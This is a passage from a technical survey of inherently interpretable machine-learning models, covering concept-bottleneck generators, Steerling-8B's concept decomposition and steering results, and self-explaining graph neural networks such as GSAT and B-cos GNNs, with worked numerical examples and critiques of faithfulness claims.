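With linear weights, the model reconstructs the data less accurately wherever the true relationship is curved. For example, no linear weight on z₁ can fit a gene well when it is active only at middle values of z₁, so the model has to use extra variables or reconstruct that gene poorly. Svensson and colleagues presented this loss of accuracy as worth accepting for readable weights.

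Linearity doesn't remove the rotation problem. Suppose that gene A has the weights (2, 0) and gene B has (0, 1), which suggests two separate biological programmes. Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees changes the weights to (1.41, −1.41) and (0.71, 0.71), which suggests that both programmes affect both genes, but the predictions stay the same. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) similarly finds that, for a related decoder for yes-or-no data, the data determine the decoder only up to a rotation as the number of observed variables grows.

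The weights explain how the model represents the whole dataset, but not why a particular cell received a high value of z₁, because the deep encoder computed that value. Networks that follow known biological pathways restrict the connections further.

### Prototypes

Prototype-based networks, in Ji and colleagues' classification, make predictions by comparing an input with representative cases learned during training. Li and colleagues, including Rudin, combined this idea with an autoencoder in 2018. Each prototype pⱼ is a point in the latent space, and the network compares it with the encoded input f(x):

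dⱼ = ‖f(x) − pⱼ‖²

A final layer computes the class scores from these distances. Because a prototype is a point in the latent space, the decoder can turn it into an image. For example, a handwritten digit might be at distance 1 from a prototype that decodes to a 4, and at distance 6 from one that decodes to a 9. The user sees both images, both distances and the weights that the final layer applies to the distances to get the answer "4".

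An arbitrary latent point may decode to a blur, so training has to keep the decoded prototypes recognisable. The objective rewards correct predictions and good reconstructions, and it also pulls each prototype towards at least one training example and each training example towards at least one prototype. ProtoVAE, from 2022, uses a VAE and gives each class several prototypes. These are the centres of the prior, so the KL penalty pulls encoded images towards them. Another term keeps the prototypes of a class from duplicating one another.

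This explains one prediction using the same distances that the final layer uses. The prototypes also summarize how the model represents each class. The explanation avoids the rotation problem because rotating the input and the prototypes together leaves every distance unchanged. But the user can't see why the encoder placed two images close together. They might share the shape of the digit, the thickness of the stroke or something that the decoded picture barely shows.

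### Classifying by generating

A generative classifier asks how well each class accounts for the input. It learns p(x | c), the probability of the data given class c, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / sum of p(x | k) p(k) over all classes k

If two classes are equally common and an input has log-likelihoods of −1,200 and −1,203 under them, the first class is about 20 times as likely, with a probability of 95%. A VAE can supply approximate likelihoods because its training objective is a lower bound on log p(x).

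Recent diffusion classifiers use image generators trained to remove noise. To classify a photo, the method adds known noise to it and has the generator predict that noise twice, once with the description "cat" and once with "dog". It repeats this with different noise and chooses the description with the smaller average error. The error is a sum over pixels, so the differences between the two average errors at each pixel form a map that adds up exactly to the margin of the decision.

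Such a map explains one prediction and needs no separate explainer. But the generator computes its prediction at each pixel from the whole image, so the evidence for "cat" at one pixel may come from elsewhere in the image, just as an attention weight in a late layer may point to a mixture of tokens. The classifier also has to account for everything in the picture. If almost all the cows in its training images stood in pastures, a cow on a beach can score badly because of the sand. The comparison is also slow. With 1,000 classes and 100 noise samples for each, one photo requires 100,000 runs of the generator, unless the method discards unlikely classes early.

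## What does a layer of named concepts add to a generative model?

People name the latent variables of a VAE after training, if at all, by varying each one and looking at the resulting images. With a concept bottleneck, designers choose the names first and then train the network to compute a value for each.

Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020. It has two steps:

x → c → y

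A deep network turns the input x, say a photo of a bird, into scores c for concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak". A much simpler model, usually a weighted sum, then predicts the species y from c alone. Training requires species and concept labels for every photo, with a separate loss for each kind of label. The weighted sum is easy to read, and a user who sees that the network has missed the hooked beak can correct that score and get a new prediction. But Debole and colleagues point out that the network that extracts the concepts is still a black box.

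### Why a generator needs an unnamed channel

A classifier can ignore anything that doesn't affect the class, but a generator has to produce every pixel. A description such as "smiling, blonde, no glasses" fits countless faces, and says nothing about the lighting or the background. Ismail and colleagues therefore gave their generators a second set of learned quantities in 2024, u, alongside the named concepts:

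x → (c, u) → y

This u, a residual channel, may also carry information about the smile. If it does, changing "smiling" to "not smiling" might have little effect, because the rest of the generator can still get the smile from u. Ismail and colleagues added a loss that pushes the vectors for unnamed content to be perpendicular to those for named concepts. This helps, but perpendicular vectors can still carry correlated information.

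The design also requires training a generator from scratch on real images with concept labels. Training one diffusion model this way takes 240 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

### Fitting a bottleneck to a finished generator

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, avoid most of this cost by leaving a pretrained generator as it is. They cut it into two parts: g₁, which turns random noise z into an internal state w, and g₂, which turns w into an image. Between them they insert a small concept-bottleneck autoencoder:

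z → g₁ → w → encoder → c → decoder → w′ → g₂ → image

Here c contains the scores for the named concepts and 40 unnamed numbers. Training changes only the encoder and decoder, and it has three objectives:

1. Reconstruction. The new state w′ and the image it produces should match the originals.
2. Concept alignment. The scores in c should match the labels that another model assigns to the image. This can be CLIP, which matches pictures with text descriptions.
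3. Intervention. After a random change to one concept in c, the labelling model should recognize the new value in the resulting image.

A user intervenes by swapping two scores. If "smiling" has a score of 2.1 and "not smiling" has −0.8, the user can request a face that doesn't smile by swapping them, without having to guess a suitable number.

Kulkarni and colleagues measured steerability, the percentage of interventions that succeed, at 25.6% for a generator built by Ismail and colleagues' method and 47.3% for the autoencoder. Training time fell from 50 to 14 hours for the image generator StyleGAN2 and from 240 to 29.5 hours for a diffusion model.

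They also tried a concept controller, which has no decoder. It predicts the concepts from w, then searches for a small change to w that switches its own prediction to the desired value, a technique borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. Steerability rose to 51.1%, and training took 6 and 8.3 hours. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average improvement of about 25% (in percentage points) and training 4 to 15 times faster. The success rate therefore roughly doubled, but about half of the interventions still failed.

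Their title calls these bottlenecks post-hoc because they are fitted after the generator is finished. By Gao and colleagues' criterion, the autoencoder is still intrinsic to the new, combined generator, because the image depends on w′ and the decoder computes w′ from c. If someone keeps using the original generator and only consults the encoder's scores, the encoder is just a probe. The concept controller is always just a probe, and Kulkarni and colleagues don't count it as inherently interpretable either.

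Even in the combined generator, unnamed numbers can carry much of the information about an image. With eight yes-or-no concepts, c has 16 named scores and 40 unnamed numbers. The intervention objective makes the unnamed numbers less likely to encode the smile, because they stay fixed while the smile has to change. However, the objective rewards images that the labelling model classifies as smiling, and people may not always agree with that model.

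### From short lists to 33,732 concepts

Early concept bottlenecks for language used short lists of concepts. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts to use with film reviews, business reviews and news. The news list consisted of categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Ismail and colleagues built a concept-bottleneck language model for proteins in the same year. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs consider lists like the one for news too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code and mathematics. For example, "sport" and "business" can't explain why a model completing a recipe produced the word "simmer".

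Their Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts. About 33,600 are topics, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and categories relevant to alignment. Labelling more than a trillion tokens by hand would be impossible, so they built an automatic system called Atlas:

1. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, writes free-form tags such as "missing dog" for 44 million short passages. This gives about 14 million different tags.
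2. A clustering algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. Atlas discards incoherent groups, uses Mistral to name the rest, and merges near-duplicates.
3. A smaller network learns from these examples and then labels all 11 billion passages in the training data.

A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the labels fitted their passages. Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, but those the smaller network assigned averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2, meaning the concept is at least minimally present, as a success.

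Work on images gives some reason for caution. Debole and colleagues tested three designs whose concept labels came from models that process both images and text. These labels sometimes differed noticeably from experts' labels, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. For example, a network may correctly classify a celebrity as male but give a false explanation because it wrongly detected a necktie. These results don't show whether Steerling's labels cause similar errors, since a language model makes many predictions from one passage instead of choosing a class.

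### How Steerling splits a word's score

Steerling's transformer produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. An ordinary language model would pass h straight to its last layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling first rewrites it as

h = known + unknown + residual

where

known = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … over the 33,732 named concepts

unknown = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … over 101,196 unnamed concepts

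residual = h − known − unknown

Each activation k or u lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the text, while the vectors K and U are the same for every text. The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels. The unnamed concepts and the residual are both residual channels in the broader sense.

The last layer is linear. If W holds a token's weights, its score is therefore

score = known · W + unknown · W + residual · W

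Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the token "goal" has W = (2, 1). The token's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, which might split as follows.

| Part | Activation × vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| "Football" (named) | 0.9 × (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 |
| "Cooking" (named) | 0.1 × (−1, 1) = (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1.0, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.5) | 1.1 |
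| Total | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

Setting "football" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 4.5. Guide Labs' definition of inherent interpretability requires this agreement.

But an exact split is easy to get. The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. One could split any language model's hidden state the same way. If Steerling recalculated the residual after removing "football", the residual would make up the difference and the score would return to 7. The split is therefore useful only if training has made the activations match the concepts they are named for and made those concepts contribute much of the model's output.

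The split into concept contributions also starts only after the transformer's 32 layers. A user can see that "football" contributed 4.5 because its activation was 0.9, but not how those layers produced that activation.

### Four losses

Steerling's main training combines four losses with equal weights:

1. The language-modelling loss rewards the model for predicting masked tokens from the rewritten hidden state.
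2. The concept loss compares the named activations with Atlas's labels.
3. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to match what remains of h after subtracting the named concepts that the labels call for. This leaves less for the residual.
4. The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts.

Atlas labels whole passages, so the concept loss has to combine the activations of the masked tokens in each passage. It uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

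1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. A high activation on any one token is enough to make the result high, so this loss doesn't train the model to identify which token the concept belongs to. It also treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent, although Atlas may have missed it.

Madsen and colleagues report a low concept loss of 0.002, but this is weak evidence that Steerling recognizes concepts well. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. In a test of Atlas's smaller network, passages received about eight concepts each. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023.

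Two further measures are meant to keep the named concepts in use. For part of the training, the labels replace the model's own activations, which limits leakage. Training also randomly drops the residual so that the model doesn't rely on it too much. Madsen and colleagues did not remove the residual completely. Doing so would force everything through the concepts, but in a smaller test model it reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from about 0.36 to 0.31.

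### How much of the score has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measure concept contribution as

(|known · W| + |unknown · W|) / (|known · W| + |unknown · W| + |residual · W|)

In the example, the named concepts contribute 4.4 in total, the unnamed one 1.5 and the residual 1.1. The concept contribution is (4.4 + 1.5) / 7.0 = 0.84, and the named concepts alone account for 0.63. If the named and unnamed totals were swapped, the concept contribution would still be 0.84, but the named share would fall to 0.21.

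Steerling's concept contribution was 0.876 after mid-training, a shorter second stage after its main pretraining. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so it is only an upper limit on the share due to named ones. The unnamed concepts seem to matter a good deal. In a smaller test model, restricting their vectors lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80. The reconstruction loss, which pushes the concept contribution up, also adjusts only the unnamed concepts, so a developer could raise the concept contribution without explaining any more of the output in words.

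The concepts' names fit reasonably well. For a sample of concepts, a language model rated how well each name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with significant off-topic tokens and 4 means a match with minor noise.

The known and unknown parts can also overlap, which is a further problem. If "football" and an unnamed concept are both active whenever a text is about football, the model can attribute its output to them in many different proportions without changing that output. The independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in mid-training but rose to 2.863 after Madsen and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions. The concept contribution also rose, to 0.893, so the instruction-tuned version attributes more of its output to concepts but separates named from unnamed concepts less cleanly.

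### Tracing outputs to the prompt and the training data

Steerling also comes with two kinds of attribution that don't use the concept split. One uses integrated gradients to find the influential tokens in a prompt. It moves each token's vector in small steps from the mask to the actual token and averages the gradients of the output score along the way. The mask is a better starting point than a row of zeros because the model was trained on it. Only the two ends of the path are states the model was trained on, not the whole path as Madsen and colleagues claim, because training never includes a token partway between the two. Like gradient-weighted attention maps, the result is a post-hoc explanation, though training with masks prepares the model for it.

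Steerling retrieves training passages with similar content to suggest where an output came from. Madsen and colleagues say this shows similarity but doesn't establish that a passage influenced the output. The similarity is also measured indirectly, because the index contains vectors from Atlas's labelling network and another learned network translates Steerling's hidden states into that form.

### Steering

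If the concepts control the output, strengthening one should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. They added each concept's vector to the transformer's hidden states at the masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards, and generated 128 tokens. Mistral Small 3.1 then gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, so it is low if either average is low.

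| Training stage | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained | Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting had the better combined score. Much of the quality gap between them arose because prompting raised quality well above that of unsteered text, while steering lowered it only from 1.108 to 0.972.

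A more serious problem was that roughly a third of concepts never activated, however strongly Madsen and colleagues injected them. They link this to less frequent concepts, but it's unclear from their wording whether they mean a third of all the concepts tested or only a third of the rarer ones. They attribute this failure to the lack of any such injections in pretraining. By their own definition, the pretrained model therefore didn't meet the validity condition for this kind of steering.

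Mid-training therefore included four short phases of steering practice on about 400 million tokens, each labeled with concepts. One new loss rewarded the model for activating the injected concept, and another rewarded it for giving more probability to words typical of that concept. Mid-training also limited each prediction to the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones, which makes the list of contributions much easier to read.

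The combined score rose to 1.148, close to the 1.156 for prompting. However, the prompting score comes from the pretrained model, and mid-training may have improved the model's response to prompts too. A shorter experiment isolated the effect of steering practice. Adding the practice to mid-training raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139, so it mainly improved the quality of steered text.

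All of these results come from Guide Labs. Mistral wrote the tags, named the concepts and judged whether steered text expressed them, so if it consistently gets a concept wrong, the scores won't show the error. The practice phases may also raise the concept score simply by teaching Steerling to use typical words.

Steering also tests something different from the exact split. In the table, "football" contributes 4.5 at the last step, so we can predict exactly what removing it there would do. The steering experiments add vectors earlier, and the remaining transformer layers change them in ways the split doesn't predict. A high steering score shows that a user can push the model towards football, but not that the "football" activation explains why the model chose "goal" without steering.

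## How do graph neural networks explain their own predictions?

A graph neural network's input already consists of parts that people can recognize, such as atoms, bonds and friendships, so it can explain its predictions without a list of named concepts like the 33,732 that Steerling's developers needed. However, message passing mixes information from these parts, which makes it hard to identify the ones that mattered to a prediction.

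### Attention along paths

Graph attention networks, which date from 2018, replace the plain sum over neighbours with a weighted average. Each node gives its neighbours weights that add up to 1, and these weights seem to show how important each edge is. But each edge has several weights, because the network computes new ones in each layer, for each head and for both directions of the edge. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, point out that combining these weights on an irregular graph is difficult.

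Suppose a two-layer network makes a prediction about Carol, who is friends with Bob and Dan. Both of them know Alice, but Carol doesn't. In the first layer, Bob gives Alice a weight of 0.8 and Dan gives her 0.3. In the second, Carol gives Bob 0.5, Dan 0.4 and herself 0.1. Alice's share of Carol's final average comes from multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52

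The weight that Bob gives Alice in the second layer is irrelevant to Carol, because nothing Bob collects in that layer reaches her. Averaging each edge's weights over the layers would still count that weight.

This is attention rollout applied to a graph, and it has the same weaknesses. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which graph attention didn't seem to provide reliable explanations.

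### Choosing a subgraph first

Most self-explaining graph networks avoid the problem by giving each edge one score before the prediction starts. They have two parts:

prediction = f(q(G))

The extractor q scores the edges of the graph G and selects an explanatory subgraph, and the classifier f makes the prediction from that subgraph. Both are usually graph networks, trained together. Training also needs a penalty, because q could otherwise select the whole graph. GISST, the model in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020), penalizes the average edge score, so each edge it keeps adds to the loss.

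Miao and colleagues' model, graph stochastic attention (GSAT), limits information instead of size. During training it works in four steps:

1. A graph network computes a state for every node.
2. For each edge, a small network turns the states of its two ends into a probability p.
3. The model keeps the edge with probability p and otherwise drops it. A smooth approximation of this random choice lets training adjust p.
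4. The same graph network reads what is left, and a final layer predicts the class.

The loss is

classification loss + β × sum over edges of [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty and r is a default probability, normally 0.7. The bracket is the KL divergence between the model's random choice and a choice that keeps every edge with probability r. It plays the same role as the penalty in a variational autoencoder.

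With r = 0.7, the bracket is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. If the class depends on a particular bond, dropping it 30% of the time causes errors, so keeping it every time reduces the prediction loss by more than the 0.36β penalty it adds. Keeping the other bonds every time doesn't reduce errors, so their p stays near 0.7. The explanation is the set of edges with p close to 1. In practice, the user ranks the edges by p and chooses a cut-off.

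GSAT doesn't predict from its explanation alone, because during training it still keeps an unimportant edge about 70% of the time. Deleting such an edge for certain would incur a larger training penalty than keeping it. The two-part formula therefore describes GSAT only loosely, and tests are needed to show whether the top-ranked edges are sufficient for the prediction.

Randomness mattered more than the penalty. Miao and colleagues used Spurious-Motif, an artificial dataset in which each graph joins a small motif, such as a house or a ring, to a larger base, such as a tree or a ladder. The motif determines the class. In one version, each class appears with a particular base in 70% of the training graphs, but bases and classes are unrelated in the test set. The AUC for ranking motif edges above the rest was 0.74 for GSAT, 0.66 without the penalty and 0.56 when p was a fixed weight instead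 of a probability.

Running a graph network once with each edge weighted by its probability isn't equivalent to averaging its results over randomly sampled subgraphs. For example, a message that goes from one node to its neighbour and back crosses the same edge twice. If the model keeps that edge half the time, the message arrives at full strength half the time, so its average strength is 0.5. With a fixed weight of 0.5, its strength is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen et al., 2024) examines how well self-explaining graph networks approximate such distributions of subgraphs. It also proposes a model, GMT, that keeps GSAT's penalty.

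Miao and colleagues also show that if the label is an invertible function of one subgraph, apart from independent noise, then selecting that subgraph is optimal for the objective that GSAT's loss approximates. Invertibility is a strong condition because it requires that the subgraph be recoverable from the noiseless label, so no two different subgraphs can lead to the same label. Their solubility example violates this condition, because they list both -OH and -NH₂ as groups that make a molecule soluble.

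### Stable subgraphs, prototypes and sums

DIR (Wu and colleagues, 2022) looks for a subgraph whose relation to the label stays the same when its surroundings change. During training it repeatedly takes graphs apart and recombines the pieces. For example, it might move a house motif from a ladder to a tree, so that an explanation that relied on the ladder would stop working. Miao and colleagues consider this far more complicated than GSAT. Using DIR's own base network on the same version of Spurious-Motif, they measured accuracies of 43.4% for DIR, 56.5% for GSAT and 38.9% for ordinary training. All three are poor, since guessing would be right a third of the time.

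ProtGNN, also from 2022, compares the encoded graph with learned prototypes of each class, much like the prototype networks for images. Its explanation is the part of the input that activated the prototypes. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that the prototypes don't show what the network looks for in a class as a whole, because removing the supposedly important ones doesn't change the predictions enough. They also criticize ProtGNN for relying on a computationally intensive tree search to match subgraphs with prototypes. They were promoting a rival model, so their criticisms need independent confirmation.

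The graph neural additive network (GNAN) extends the lender's additive model to graphs. As *SuperMAN* (2025) describes it, GNAN applies a separate small network to each feature of each node and adds up the results. A chemist can plot how much each feature contributes, but the model can't represent interactions between features of the same atom. For example, one molecule might consist of a charged nitrogen and an uncharged carbon, and another of an uncharged nitrogen and a charged carbon. Their contributions add up to the same total, so GNAN can't recognize a rule about charged nitrogen. *SuperMAN* proposes letting chosen features share a network, so that the model can represent their interactions, but this leaves only one joint contribution for the group.

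### Exact contributions from every node

B-cos graph networks keep the interactions and still produce contributions that add up exactly. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, adapted the design from image networks in May 2026. They replace each ordinary layer with a transformation that responds strongly only when the input points in the same direction as the weights:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos|ᴮ × (sign of cos)

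Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input and cos is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit-length weights w. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2 it equals |cos| × (w · x), so for any given input it is a weighted sum with weights |cos| × w.

Suppose node A has the features (3, 0), its neighbour B has (0, 4), and the network adds them to get (3, 4). If the weights w are (0.6, 0.8), they point in the same direction as the input, so cos is 1 and the output is 5. Node A contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and node B contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If w were (1, 0), cos would be 0.6, and the output would be 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 instead of the ordinary weighted sum of 3.

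Stacking such layers multiplies their weights together, and summing over neighbours keeps the output a weighted sum of the input features. For each input, the whole network therefore reduces to a single weighted sum, which divides the class score among all the features of all the nodes. Computing this breakdown takes one forward and one backward pass.

Groß and colleagues say this makes the explanations faithful by construction, but exact addition doesn't guarantee faithfulness. If we remove node A, the input becomes (0, 4), cos drops to 0.8 and the output is 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56, not the 3.2 implied by the list of contributions. The weights depend on the whole input, so removing one node also changes what the others contribute. In Guide Labs' terms, the contributions satisfy nativeness but not necessarily agreement. Groß and colleagues list testing faithfulness on familiar inputs as future work.

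They measured how well the top-ranked nodes matched planted answers. They selected as many top-ranked nodes as the true motif has, then divided the number of nodes the two sets shared by the number of distinct nodes across both. For example, getting four nodes of a five-node motif right gives 4/6 = 0.67. The three datasets were artificial motifs, molecules with a ring and two halogen atoms, and handwritten digits converted into graphs.

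| Method | Motifs | Halogen rings | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. B-cos took about 1 millisecond per graph, while GNNExplainer took around 300. B-cos explanations cover nodes and their features but don't give separate contributions for edge attributes, such as the type of a chemical bond. The method also requires plain sums over neighbours, so it doesn't yet work with graph attention.

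### Accuracy compared with ordinary graph networks

Groß and colleagues trained the two self-explaining networks and an ordinary one on the same data. All three were versions of the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard design that adds up the states of neighbouring nodes. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Dataset | Ordinary GIN | B-cos | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial motifs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
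| Halogen rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Communities in a network (PATTERN) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Activity against lung cancer (NCI1) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| HIV inhibition (MolHIV) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

B-cos did worse on the two sets of real molecules. Its advantage on digits may be smaller than it looks, because the paper elsewhere gives the ordinary network a score of about 0.90. GSAT's poor result on PATTERN is not very surprising, since the task is to classify individual nodes and Miao and colleagues designed GSAT to classify whole graphs. Groß and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the accuracy originally reported for GSAT with their own base networks.

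Miao and colleagues had found almost no loss of performance with GSAT. Adding it to GIN changed the AUC on MolHIV from 0.767 to 0.765 and the accuracy on digits from 95.7% to 96.2%. On the version of Spurious-Motif described above, GSAT raised GIN's accuracy from 39.0% to 49.1%, but with a more elaborate base network it lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 64.4%. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) also compared GSAT with GIN on five real datasets in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. GSAT scored two points below GIN on three of them and one or two points above it on the other two.

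A subgraph selector therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy much in whole-graph classification. This could be because the selector barely restricts the classifier, as GSAT's treatment of unimportant edges suggests.

### The smallest subgraph that gives the same answer

Azzolin and colleagues asked what GSAT, GISST and similar networks would select if training worked perfectly. They assumed that the classifier is always right and that each edge is either clearly selected or clearly not. The classification loss is then at its minimum, so only the penalty can still fall. For GSAT, each selected edge adds ln(1/r) to the penalty, the 0.36 from before, and the other edges add nothing. The total loss is therefore lowest when the network selects the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the full graph.

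An earlier version of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* calls this a "trivial explanation". The published version changes the term to "minimal explanation" and attributes it only to some popular models.

If a network explains its prediction with the smallest subgraph that preserves it, how informative the explanation is depends on the question. For example, a graph with five nodes, A to E, and the edges A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D and D–E forms a triangle with a tail. If the network detects triangles, the smallest subgraph that still gets the answer "yes" is the triangle, which is what a user would want to see.

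Now suppose the network detects rings of four nodes, so the answer is "no". Node E alone doesn't contain a ring of four either, so it counts as a full explanation, as does any other single node. The same node would also explain why the graph has no ring of five or six.

The explanation for a "yes" can be just as uninformative. Suppose the network checks whether every node has at least one link. The edge D–E and its two end nodes pass this test on their own, so the edge is a trivial explanation. It is also a trivial explanation for a network that only checks whether the graph has any link. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these two networks have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so a user couldn't tell which rule the network follows even from many such explanations.

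### Prime implicants and their price

A stricter kind of explanation, the prime implicant, comes from research on logic. It is a subgraph that gives the same prediction no matter which of the missing nodes and edges are put back, and removing any part of it would break this guarantee. The table compares the two kinds of explanation on the five-node graph.

| Question | Answer | Trivial explanation | Prime implicant |
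|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a triangle? | Yes | A–B, B–C, A–C | The same |
| Is there a ring of four? | No | Any single node | Any single node |
| Does every node have a link? | Yes | Any single edge | Three edges that touch all five nodes, such as A–B, C–D, D–E |

In the last row, D–E is no longer enough, because putting back node A without its edges would leave A isolated. The explanation must include an edge at every node, which distinguishes this rule from "has any link at all". Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation are the same whenever the network predicts "yes" for a question of the form "is there a…?". This supports using subgraph selectors to detect motifs, including many of the chemical groups that interest chemists.

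Prime implicants don't help with the missing ring, however. Putting back parts of a graph can't create a ring that the full graph lacks, so a single node is still enough to explain the prediction. No small part of a graph can show that a pattern is absent from the whole.

Prime implicants can also be very large. In a graph of 100 nodes, showing that every node has a link takes at least 50 edges. Checking a prime implicant is also hard, because it generally means running the network on the explanation plus every possible combination of the remaining edges. If 35 edges remain, there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, combinations. The extension sufficiency test therefore relies on sampling.

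Requiring explanations to be necessary as well as sufficient makes them larger again. If the task is to detect whether the five-node graph has any link, one edge is sufficient but not necessary, because deleting it leaves four others. Only an explanation with all five edges scores above zero on necessity. Azzolin and colleagues' faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so a single edge scores zero and the whole graph scores highest. A network can therefore select exactly the kind of subgraph it was trained to select and still get a faithfulness score of zero.

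### Adding a second channel

Azzolin and colleagues' solution is a dual-channel network that doesn't require every reason to be a subgraph. It pairs a subgraph selector with a linear model whose only input is the sum of all the nodes' features. A small logic-based network then combines the two results and shows how much each contributed. During training, it gradually pushes its inputs towards 0 or 1, because intermediate values could leak information that the stated rule doesn't contain.

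One test of the dual-channel network used graphs with red and blue nodes, where the task was to say which colour was more common. A subgraph is an awkward way to explain a majority, and the network relied instead on its linear part, which learned to compare the two counts. Removing the linear part reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%, while removing the subgraph selector barely changed it.

In a second task, a graph belonged to the positive class if it contained a ring and at least two red nodes. The network used both channels, and removing either reduced accuracy to 50–60%. The linear part learned an average threshold of 1.23 red nodes, which for whole numbers means at least two, so the selector only had to detect the ring.

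The real datasets showed smaller gains. On AIDS, a set of compounds labelled by their activity against HIV, the F1 score rose from 97% to 99% when the model relied on the linear channel. After the researchers gave the linear model a way to count nodes and penalized complexity more heavily, it could classify the compounds almost perfectly by checking whether they had more than about 13 atoms. A subgraph explanation on this dataset could therefore look chemically meaningful even though size alone is nearly enough to predict the label. On most of the other datasets, the second channel changed the scores by no more than a point.

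It also doesn't help with every question that subgraphs handle badly. A sum of node features can't show whether some node is isolated, so the subgraph selector would still have to handle the rule about links in the five-node example. Results on unfamiliar graphs were also uneven. On one test of motifs attached to new bases, the second channel lowered GSAT's accuracy from 57% to 49%, but on another, accuracy rose from 67% to 72%.

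### Comparison with random subgraphs

The formal results assume perfect training. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested actual trained networks in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, using GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, another prototype model. They recorded how often a network's prediction changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when they kept only the explanatory subgraph and when they removed it. They repeated this with random subgraphs of equal size.

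The random subgraphs were often about as good as the explanations, and sometimes better. On molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, keeping only GISST's explanation changed the outcome in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for a random subgraph. One version of PIGNN did much better on the same data, with 7% for its explanations and 20% for random subgraphs.

The same version classified artificial motifs with 100% accuracy, but removing its explanations changed the outcome in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% when random subgraphs were removed. Keeping only the explanation should have preserved the outcome, but it changed in 59% of cases, compared with 50% when only random subgraphs were kept. The network had clearly found the motifs, but its explanations highlighted other parts of the graph.

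On 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, ProtGNN's predicted probabilities barely changed when its input was limited to its own explanation. They also barely changed with a random subgraph, so the result, which would have looked excellent without this baseline, reveals little about the explanation.

Christiansen and colleagues call their results preliminary. They averaged over only five runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Cutting a graph apart can also produce inputs unlike anything in training, though this is true of the random subgraphs too. The study did not include GSAT, but Azzolin and colleagues later compared GSAT's explanations with shuffled ones. On motifs attached to different bases, the shuffled explanations scored 78% as high on faithfulness as the real ones. For SMGNN, a variant of GISST that they built, the figure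 was 100%.

The final layer of a prototype network uses the input's similarities to the prototypes, so an explanation in terms of prototypes is faithful. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that errors arise when the software translates each prototype into nodes and edges of the input to show it to a user, because this translation is usually inexact.

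## Can an explanation that feeds the prediction still miss the reason?

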